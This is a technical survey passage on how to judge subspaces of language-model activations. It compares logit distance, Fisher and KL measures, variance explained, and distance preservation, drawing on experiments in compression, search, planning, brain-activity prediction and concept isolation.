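V is the size of the vocabulary, and each sum covers every pair of tokens t and s once. The Pythia-1B unembedding has 50,304 rows, which makes about 1.3 billion pairs. D weights them all equally, although nearly all of them include a token that has no realistic chance of coming next. F puts almost all of its weight on pairs in which both tokens are plausible.

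Suppose that in the earlier example, "She poured the milk into the ___", the model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 50% each. Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. For this change, D is 0.5, F is 0.125 and K is 0.120. The two words account for all of F but only 2/V of D.

Suppose instead that both logits rise by 10. D is then about 200, or 400 times as large, but the probabilities stay the same. The probabilities also barely change if the logits of two very unlikely tokens move by 0.5 in opposite directions. In that case, D is again 0.5, and F is almost zero.

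### The directions that the unembedding amplifies least

The singular value decomposition of the unembedding sorts the directions of the activation space by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. It gives a set of perpendicular directions vᵢ, each with a singular value σᵢ and a pattern aᵢ of length 1 across the vocabulary. Moving the activation by ε along vᵢ changes the logits by εσᵢaᵢ, so

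D = ε²σᵢ² and F = ½ε²σᵢ² Varₚ(aᵢ),

where Varₚ is the variance weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The singular value cancels out of the ratio F/D, which is simply ½Varₚ(aᵢ). A direction can thus have a small singular value, because most of the vocabulary varies little along it, and still have a large effect on the prediction for its logit distance, because the few plausible tokens differ along it. The highest possible ratio is 1/4, which the "cup" and "glass" example reaches.

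Xu tested the seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B, and the Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model read 128 tokens from each of 1,536 web documents and predicted the next token. Xu used 512 of the documents to compute an average activation and the other 1,024 for the tests.

For each test document, Xu took the component of the last activation along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, and replaced that component with its average. Those 5% amount to 26 directions in the smallest model and 205 in the largest. For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces, and rescaled each change to the same length. Without the rescaling, the directions with small singular values could have a larger effect merely because activations vary more along them.

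In every model, D was 9% to 29% of its value for random changes. But K was several times its value for random changes, for example 3.5 times in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times in Qwen3-1.7B. The most probable token changed in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes.

The loss, which is the negative log probability of the token that actually came next, rose by between 0.17 and 1.23, several times as much as it did for random changes. Halving the token's probability would raise the loss by 0.69.

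These averages come mostly from the tenth of documents with the most extra loss. K exceeded its random counterpart in only 47% to 68% of all documents, and in the median document the extra loss was close to zero.

The small directions change the prediction more than other directions do relative to how far they move the logits, but they are not the most important directions overall. In nine of the ten models, replacing the component along the 5% of directions with the largest singular values raised the loss at least as much as replacing the component along the small directions. Changes along the leading principal components of the activations also altered the predictions 2.0 to 7.6 times as much as random changes of the same length.

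To show this across the whole space, Xu sorted the directions by singular value into twenty groups and divided each group's F/D by the F/D for random subspaces. The resulting values, which Xu calls the *consequence spectrum*, are between about 0.5 and 2 for most groups but rise steeply over the last few. The group with the smallest singular values has the highest value in every model, from 12 to 38.

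The result also almost always held when Xu varied the token position, replaced the web text with computer code or used instruction-tuned models. Across the 56 combinations of model, text and position, the equal-length comparison failed only once, for Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code.

### Why these directions matter

The pair formula suggests that the two most probable tokens should differ a lot along the small directions. To check this, Xu took the difference between the two tokens' rows in the unembedding and measured what share of its squared length lay along those directions. For the two most probable tokens, the share was several times the 5% expected of a random direction. For two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, it was about 2%.

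Most of this is a property of common tokens in general. Two tokens drawn in proportion to how often the model predicts them had 7 to 11 times the share of a random pair. The leading candidates in a document exceeded that by 29% to 59%. The extra loss was concentrated in the documents where this share was large.

Another test flattened the predictions by dividing all the logits by a temperature T, which brings the probabilities closer together as T grows. When all tokens are equally likely, F weights all pairs equally, as D does, so the effect should disappear. At T = 0.5, K was 3.6 to 10.4 times its value for random changes. At T = 8, it was 0.09 to 0.30 times that value, which matches the ratio for D.

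Xu also replaced the small-direction component of one document's activation with that of a second document, whose most probable token was the first document's second most probable. In nine of the ten models, this moved the odds between the first document's top two tokens towards the second document's odds. In the median case, it closed 15% to 54% of the gap beyond what random replacements closed. The small directions therefore partly determine the choice between the top tokens, although the effect in Qwen3-8B was too uncertain to confirm.

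### What goes wrong when compression ranks by singular value

Some compression methods shrink a matrix by dropping the directions with the smallest singular values. This gives the closest approximation to the matrix, but Xu's result suggests that the method is a bad choice for the unembedding. Xu tested it by dropping 5%, 10% or 20% of the directions without retraining, replacing them with the average activation each time.

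Dropping the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than dropping random directions did, in every model and at every size. When 20% of the directions were dropped, the difference was 0.11 to 1.24. Xu then ranked the same singular directions by the average Fisher term for removing each one, computed on the documents set aside earlier. Dropping 20% of the directions by this ranking raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 less than dropping random directions did.

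A third method complicates the case against distance. It chose the subspace whose removal would cause the smallest squared error in the logits on real activations. Although this criterion measures only distance, at 20% the method did better than the Fisher ranking in nine of the ten models. Ranking by singular value failed largely because it ignores how much the activations vary along each direction, which this method takes into account.

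The same point applies to preservation scores. At the two layers before the end, the small directions held 1.5 to 6.6 times their proportional share of the activations' variance, or roughly 8% to 33% of the total. Losing that much variance would at least partly show up in Euclidean distances between activations. These directions look unimportant when distances are measured between logits instead.

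### Do the small directions matter in earlier layers?

Xu's experiments cover only the last activation, in models of up to 8 billion parameters and on texts of at most 128 tokens. Changes in earlier layers pass through the rest of the network, which may amplify them or cancel them out.

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, altered the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values at intermediate layers of Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, each input was a string of 64 random tokens followed by the same string, which language models normally copy almost perfectly. The researchers swapped the components along the altered directions between inputs at four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell nearly to zero when the first of the four layers was anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20.

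General damage to the model could cause the same drop, so as a control they exchanged components in a subspace with middling singular values, made large enough that the exchange raised the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. This left copying in Qwen3-8B largely intact. The original exchange reduced Llama's accuracy less than Qwen's, but still more than the control did.

They also used questions paired with a passage whose answer contradicted the real-world fact (NQ-Swap), and yes-or-no questions about cities with no passage. This time they shuffled the components among the tokens of each input in layers 20 to 23. The table gives the share of questions on which the model preferred the answer in the passage or, for cities, the true answer.

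| Model and questions | Unchanged | Small directions shuffled | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, cities | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The small directions seem to help these models use what is in the prompt, much more in Qwen than in Llama. Kuleshova and colleagues matched the control by its effect on ordinary text rather than by the length of the change, so their result, unlike Xu's, doesn't show that these directions have a larger effect per unit of distance. Their result does show that later layers can depend on directions that hardly affect the logits directly.

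### Measuring distances between the predictions themselves

A researcher who cares about predictions can also skip the activations and measure how far apart the predictions are. Picozzi uses the Fisher–Rao distance, which for two sets of next-token probabilities p and q is

d = 2 arccos Σ √(pₜqₜ).

The distance d is 0 for identical predictions and π for predictions with no token in common. Between the even split over "cup" and "glass" and the split of 73% to 27%, it is 0.48. For small changes, d² is close to 2F, so d gives the most weight to the plausible tokens, as K does.

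Picozzi gave ten models the same 200 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia and built a matrix of these distances between predictions for each model. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.88, compared with 0.62 for mid-layer activations and 0.61 for last-layer activations. Similar spelling in the sentence beginnings explained almost none of the agreement between predictions.

Picozzi's use of cosine distance for the activations may explain part of the gap. But the agreement between activation distances also fell steadily when Picozzi applied random invertible linear transformations that left the predictions unchanged.

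A subspace's distances can be compared with distances between the model's predictions instead of distances in the full layer. Haim and McNamee made a similar comparison when they checked whether angles between activations tracked differences in predictions. The prediction distances cover only the next token, so a subspace chosen to match them could merge the many belief states in RRXOR that differ only in their predictions for later tokens.

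To apply the same idea to a single change at an earlier layer, Picozzi uses the approximation

K ≈ ½ δhᵀ(JᵀHJ)δh,

where δh is the change to the activation, J records how much each number in the last activation responds to each number in the earlier one, and H is the covariance of the unembedding's rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. At the last layer, this is just the Fisher term. In 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, small changes to the activations altered the prediction by almost exactly the expected amount, with a median ratio of 1.000 and a range of 0.948 to 1.224.

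Size alone is sometimes a decent guide to K. In each of 303 tests, Picozzi switched off one feature of a sparse autoencoder in Pythia-410M. The feature's activation strength had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the resulting K, compared with 0.997 for a version of the formula above.

The gap was much wider when the aim was to push a model towards a chosen answer. For the same progress towards that answer, updates that took the most direct route in Euclidean distance caused about 11 to 127 times as much total change in the predictions as updates that used the formula.

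### What a distance can guarantee

A distance between logits does put a limit on the prediction change. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that

K ≤ D/2,

so two activations whose logits are close enough must give nearly the same prediction. Xu's results are consistent with this, because D was smaller for the small directions than for random ones but still far from zero.

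The limit is usually too loose to be useful. Suppose every logit in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens shifts independently by about 0.1. D is then about 500, so the limit on K is 250, but K itself would be about 0.005 or less.

The reverse guarantee is even weaker. Nielsen and colleagues show that a small K limits D only if every token's probability is at least some minimum τ. D is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times K. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that without such a minimum, K between two models can be arbitrarily small while their activations remain dissimilar.

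This matters when a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In experiments with image classifiers, Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to match the teacher's probabilities could lose concepts that a linear probe detected in the teacher's activations. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved those concepts better.

A preservation score does not provide even the loose guarantee. The limit on K depends on the size of one particular change in the logits, but Spearman's rho ignores sizes and variance explained averages over all inputs. A subspace with a rho of 0.99 could still omit the difference between "cup" and "glass".

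A distance-preservation score can help show which inputs remain distinguishable after projection. A later computation that receives only the projected activations could tell apart two inputs that stay well separated in the subspace, although the model may not use the difference. It could not tell them apart if they projected to exactly the same point.

A researcher can test whether a subspace holds what the model needs by replacing everything outside it with the average activation, letting the model finish its computation, and measuring K and the loss. Tiblias and colleagues' test with noise inside the date subspaces showed that the model needed something in those subspaces, but not that they were enough on their own.

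## When does distance structure matter more than variance explained?

Distance structure matters more when a later step compares the projected activations by distance, as search engines, clustering algorithms and some planning systems do. Variance explained is the better criterion when the goal is to reconstruct the activations from fewer numbers. A subspace can score low on both and still work well for predicting data from outside the model or isolating a single concept.

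### Search and clustering

A search system can store each document's embedding, a list of numbers much like an activation, and answer a query by finding the documents whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. Projecting the embeddings onto fewer dimensions makes the search faster but can change which documents are nearest, and therefore which ones the system returns. Neighbour overlap directly measures how many of the nearest neighbours stay the same after projection.

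*CART* (2026), a method for finding recurring narratives in text, gives both measures for embeddings of parliamentary paragraphs:

| Principal components | Variance explained | Ten nearest neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 34% |
| 100 | 57% | 67% |
| 200 | 72% | 81% |
| 400 | 84% | 91% |

Distance preservation and variance explained rise together for these embeddings, so variance explained is a rough guide to how well distances are preserved. It can be a much worse guide elsewhere, as it was for the ocean and atmosphere model that De Paepe and De Cruz compressed.

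Zhang and Zhao (2025) object in *RAE* that PCA maximises variance and does not optimise for preserving nearest neighbours. They instead train one matrix to reduce each embedding to fewer dimensions and another to reconstruct the original, with a penalty on large weights. This method preserved more of these neighbours than the others they tried, including PCA.

Their explanation is less convincing. They argue that the penalty limits how unevenly the map can stretch the differences between embeddings. But any linear map to fewer dimensions sends some differences to zero, as the line in the toy example did with A–D, so no such limit can hold for every possible pair. With centred data and a small penalty, the exact minimum of their loss also keeps the same subspace as PCA and only shrinks its weaker directions, so any gain over PCA would have to come from the scaling or from training that stopped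 before reaching the minimum.

Clustering tolerates more distortion than search. The common k-means algorithm assigns each embedding to the nearest of several cluster centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. An error in a distance matters only if it changes which centre is nearest. Kuffo and Boncz (2026), in *Stop Indexing at Full Precision*, found that the difference between an embedding's distances to its nearest and second-nearest centres was two to three times the difference between its distances to the second and third. They projected embeddings with PCA and reduced each remaining number to a single bit, which cut storage by a factor of 60. The resulting clusters were within 1% of the quality of those from the full embeddings.

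### Planning towards a goal

Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, studied a planner that chooses its actions by distance. (The first author is not the Hu who simulated the two spheres.) A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to predict the embedding of a future image instead of its pixels. The planner uses it as follows:

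1. An encoder turns the current image and an image of the goal into embeddings of 192 numbers each.
2. The planner proposes up to 300 sequences of actions.
3. A second network predicts the embedding that each sequence would lead to.
4. The planner scores each sequence by the squared Euclidean distance from its predicted embedding to the goal's, then searches again near the best ones.
5. It carries out actions from the winning sequence and plans again.

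If the embeddings barely change with the position of the object that the planner has to move, the scores in step 4 give the planner little guidance. Hu, Dubost and colleagues tested an existing model, LeWorldModel, on five simulated tasks by comparing the distances between image embeddings with the distances between the true states, such as the positions and angles of the objects. In Reacher, where the model moves a jointed arm, Spearman's rho between the two sets of distances was only 0.18, even though a linear regression recovered every state variable from the embeddings with an R² above 0.99.

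Both results are possible because a regression can scale up a weak direction, while Euclidean distance uses each direction at its existing scale. LeWorldModel's training pushes the embeddings towards equal variance in every direction, so a few state variables have little influence on distance. Suppose each of the six state variables in Push-T, a block-pushing task, had its own direction among the embedding's 192. If all directions had equal variance, the correlation between squared distances in the state and in the embedding would be √(6/192), or 0.18. Halving the spread along those six directions would lower it to about 0.04, although a regression could still recover the state perfectly.

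Their remedy, SCALE, adds a term to the training loss. At each step it samples 4,096 pairs of images, half from within the same short clip and half from different episodes, and computes

loss = 1 − (correlation between squared embedding distances and squared state distances).

The true states are needed only during training, and the planner stays the same. As a control, Hu, Dubost and colleagues trained another version to predict the states from the embeddings, which makes the states easier to decode without requiring them to affect distances. The table gives Spearman's rho between embedding and state distances and the planner's success rate averaged over five search budgets.

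| Task | Rho: original | Rho: control | Rho: SCALE | Success: original | Success: control | Success: SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

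SCALE raised success on every task, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points. The clearest evidence that distance structure matters comes from Two-Room, a navigation task, where the control gained less than one point. But on Push-T, the control did slightly better than SCALE with almost no change in rho. This may be because the control also predicted future embeddings more accurately on that task.

Rho is a poor guide for comparing different kinds of models. DINO-WM, which uses image features from an earlier model, had a rho of 0.70 on Push-T but succeeded only 51.7% of the time. Its predictions of future embeddings had about eight times the error of LeWorldModel's. On PointMaze, it had the lowest rho, 0.50, but the highest success rate, 90.4%. Putting too much weight on the distance term can also lower success. In a single training run on PointMaze, raising the weight from 0.03 to 1 lowered success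 from 91.7% to 75.2%, below the 80.2% achieved without the term.

A planner also needs only the best candidate, and a correlation over many pairs is a poor measure of whether the planner will find it. Hu, Dubost and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the chosen candidate can be than the best one. Even with perfect predictions, 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.99, the bound allows a choice whose squared distance from the goal state is about 3.5 standard deviations larger than the best candidate's.

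### Small maps that keep relations between points

When a map has only a few directions, each one may be necessary to preserve the points' relative positions. Shahzad (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Learn Structure-Preserving Maps?*, tested this in a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An autoencoder compressed each image to eight numbers. Shahzad then turned the top four principal components of those numbers into four angles, and the angles into a target vector of 16 numbers. Each of the 16 is a product of four factors, one per angle, and each factor is either the cosine or the sine of half its angle.

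A network learned to predict the angles from the eight numbers. The score was the average error in the dot product between pairs of 16-number vectors. These vectors all have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their dot product, and preserving dot products also preserves distances.

Shahzad approximated the network by a linear map, whose four singular values were about 5.5, 5.3, 1.3 and 0.8. The weakest direction accounts for only 1% of the sum of the squared singular values, but dropping it raised the inner-product error from 0.044 to 0.111. Dropping the two weakest raised it to 0.187, and keeping only the strongest raised it to 0.262.

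The likely reason is that a singular value measures how strongly the map amplifies a direction, not how much the images vary along it. The targets divide each principal component by its standard deviation, so a component that varies widely needs only a small weight to have its full effect on the angles. Ranking the unembedding's directions by singular value failed for a similar reason. Shahzad's result therefore gives more reason to distrust singular values than to distrust variance.

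The experiment used one autoencoder, 5,000 training images and three training runs. The subspaces from different runs nearly shared two directions, but their other two directions differed by 38 to 85 degrees. Interpreting any one of the weak directions would be risky, even though the map needed all four directions.

### Predicting something outside the model

Neither variance nor distance preservation identifies the directions that best predict an outside measurement. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) examined how many dimensions of language models' activations are needed to predict brain activity in people listening to a podcast, watching a film or hearing stories.

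They found the subspace with reduced-rank regression:

1. Fit a ridge regression from the activations to all the brain recordings at once.
2. Find the k patterns across the recordings that account for most of the regression's predictions.
3. Keep the k directions of the activation space that produce those patterns.
4. Project the activations onto these directions, fit a new regression, and test it on held-out recordings.

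For comparison, they replaced steps 1 to 3 with the top k principal components of the activations and looked for the smallest k that recovered nearly all of the predictive accuracy. To keep the best recording sites from determining k, they required the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of accuracy across sites to each reach 99% of their maximum. They excluded any percentile that had almost no accuracy to recover.

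Reduced-rank regression needed tens of dimensions (20 on average for the podcast), while PCA generally needed hundreds. In Gaussian data, the top k principal components are also the best k directions for preserving squared distances, so this result counts against both variance explained and distance preservation as criteria.

The fitted subspace also worked for people whose data were not used to learn it. Paris and Finn learned it from all participants but one, then fitted only the final regression to the person left out. For the podcast and the stories, this subspace needed about as many dimensions as one fitted with that person's data. Subspaces transferred less well between datasets, but still better than principal components did.

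The gap is large partly because the 99% threshold is strict, and it narrows at lower thresholds. The subspace also depends on what the recordings measure. It was better than PCA for decoding how loud the speech was, even though the language models received only a transcript, so it probably contains text features that correlate with loudness.

### Compression and noise removal

Variance explained is the right measure when the goal is to store activations in less space and rebuild them later. Replacing each activation with its projection loses the part outside the subspace, so the average squared error of the rebuilt activations equals the variance left out. The top principal components minimize this error among subspaces of the same dimension. Barez and colleagues list this optimal reconstruction among PCA's strengths, along with its speed and stability.

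If 256 principal components explain 95% of the variance in a layer with 4,096 numbers per activation, keeping only those components cuts storage by a factor of 16 and leaves an average squared error equal to 5% of the variance. If the next step is linear and stretches no vector by more than a factor of g, the average squared error in its output is at most g² times the variance lost.

A subspace can have a high distance correlation and still reconstruct the activations poorly. In the layer described earlier, with one strong direction and 990 weak ones, the strong direction reproduced the squared distances well, but reconstructing the activations from it alone would lose 91% of their variance.

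Variance is also a natural criterion for removing noise when the signal is strong along a few directions and the noise is spread thinly over all directions. Suppose a layer has 1,000 directions with a noise variance of 1 in each, and the signal adds a variance of 5 in ten of them. The total signal variance is 50 and the total noise variance is 1,000. If the sample is large enough to find the top ten principal components, they keep all of the signal variance and only 10 of the noise variance.

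As in the two-sphere simulation, this subspace would score poorly against the full space's distances, mainly because the projection removes noise.

This argument fails if weak directions carry information that someone needs. Barez and colleagues point out that much of the interesting information in activations depends on the region or context, so variance across the whole sample can miss it. In benchmarks they cite, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour. If a model has to keep running on the compressed activations, the change in its predictions is a better criterion than variance or distance.

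### Squared distance splits across subspaces

A subspace that holds a single concept should not preserve the distances of the whole layer, because those distances also depend on everything else that the layer encodes. The split is exact for squared distances. If perpendicular subspaces 1 to S together fill the activation space, and P₁ to P_S are the projections onto them, then

‖x − y‖² = ‖P₁(x − y)‖² + … + ‖P_S(x − y)‖².

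We can rotate the space so that each subspace has its own set of axes, without changing any distances. Squared distance is the sum of the squared differences along each axis, so grouping the axes by subspace splits that sum into one part per subspace. In the toy example, the squared distance between A and C is 5, with 4 along the line and 1 at right angles to it. Between C and D it is 20, with 4 along the line and 16 at right angles.

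A subspace with 4% of the variance supplies 4% of the average squared distance, because average squared distance is proportional to variance. Only a limited number of subspaces can preserve distances well. If the subspaces are statistically independent, the squared correlations between each subspace's squared distances and the full squared distances add up to 1. With 12 subspaces that contribute equally, each has a correlation of only 0.29, even if each captures its own concept perfectly. If one subspace had a correlation of 0.9, any other could have at most 0.44.

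### Neighbour distance minimisation

Neighbour distance minimisation, which Huang and Hahn presented at ICLR 2026, looks for such a set of subspaces without labels. It uses distances within each subspace but does not measure how well any subspace preserves distances in the full layer.

Some features exclude one another. For example, the previous word cannot be both "the" and "under". Suppose an activation combines one of 20 possible previous words with one of 20 possible topics, and the two kinds of information occupy perpendicular subspaces. Projected onto the first subspace, the activations fall in just 20 places, so nearly every one has a close neighbour. Projected onto a subspace that mixes the two, they can fall in up to 400 places, and their nearest neighbours are further away.

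Huang and Hahn therefore search for a rotation R of the activation space that minimises

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(hₙ⁽ˢ⁾, nearest other activation in subspace s),

where N is the number of activations and hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the rotated activation Rhₙ in subspace s. The nearest neighbour can be a different activation in each subspace. Because R is a rotation, it cannot reduce the loss by shrinking the whole space.

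A second justification does not require features to be strictly mutually exclusive. Short distances to nearest neighbours indicate low entropy, meaning that the activations are concentrated in few places. Rotation leaves the entropy of the full space unchanged, so lowering the entropies of the separate subspaces makes the subspaces more independent. The argument is loose because the entropy estimate uses the logarithm of each distance, and Huang and Hahn left the logarithm out after finding that it did not help.

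The method must also determine the number of subspaces and the size of each. For GPT-2 Small, it began with 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions each. After some training, it estimated the mutual information between every pair of subspaces, which measures how much one reveals about the other, and divided this by the pair's combined number of dimensions. It merged the pairs above a threshold, then repeated the training and merging until no pair exceeded the threshold. The best run ended with 11 to 13 subspaces, depending on the layer.

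In small artificial networks where Huang and Hahn knew the correct feature groups, the method recovered two and four groups correctly. When the groups contained more features, some of the subspaces were imperfect.

Huang and Hahn tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They replaced the activations in one subspace at a time with those from a sentence with the year 1701. Replacing one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, while the next most effective replacement lowered it by 5.4. The most effective subspace held only about 3.6% of the layer's variance. The two subspaces with the most variance held about 40% between them, but replacing them lowered the probability by only 1.2 and 0.7 points. A researcher who chose subspaces by variance,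 or by how well they preserved the layer's distances, would probably have missed the one with the largest effect on the answer.

The average concentration score of 0.71 mentioned earlier came from the best of 24 combinations of settings, which Huang and Hahn chose using the same five tests. The others scored between 0.52 and 0.71, all above principal components. Some did no better than clusters of sparse-autoencoder features, which scored 0.56 on average and concentrated the effect more strongly than the best run in two of the five tests.

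Comparing activations that are close together within a subspace can show what it encodes. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn collected activations that pointed in nearly the same direction within a subspace and looked at the texts they came from. In one subspace the texts shared the current word, and in others they shared the previous word, the position in the text or the topic. Some of the smaller subspaces had no clear meaning.

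Huang and Hahn also tested two larger models on prompts that stated something false, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked which prize he had won. Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the prompt about 60% of the time and otherwise answered from memory. When they replaced the values in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person, about whom the model had no memorized facts, the model followed the original prompt every time. Replacing the same subspace with values from a prompt that disrupted only the false statement did not change the share of answers from memory. A different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of the prompt. Nobody has traced how these models do the task, so the subspaces cannot be checked against a known mechanism.

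The method assumes that one set of perpendicular subspaces suits every input. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead models the activation space as many local regions, each with its own few directions of variation. This may work better for concepts that vary along different directions in different contexts, because a single global subspace would be either too small or too mixed for them.

### Which criterion for which purpose?

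| Purpose | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour search | Neighbour overlap, for as many neighbours as the search returns |
| Clustering | Share of activations that stay in the same cluster |
| Planning towards a goal | Rank correlation with distances between true states, accuracy of predicted embeddings, and success rate |
| A small map that keeps relations between points | Error in distances or inner products after dropping each direction in turn |
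| Predicting outside data | Held-out accuracy for each number of dimensions |
| Compression | Variance explained |
| Removing noise | Variance explained if the signal is stronger than the noise, otherwise agreement with a second recording |
| Isolating one concept | Effect of swapping the subspace between inputs, and what near neighbours within it share |
| Keeping the model's predictions | Change in the predictions |
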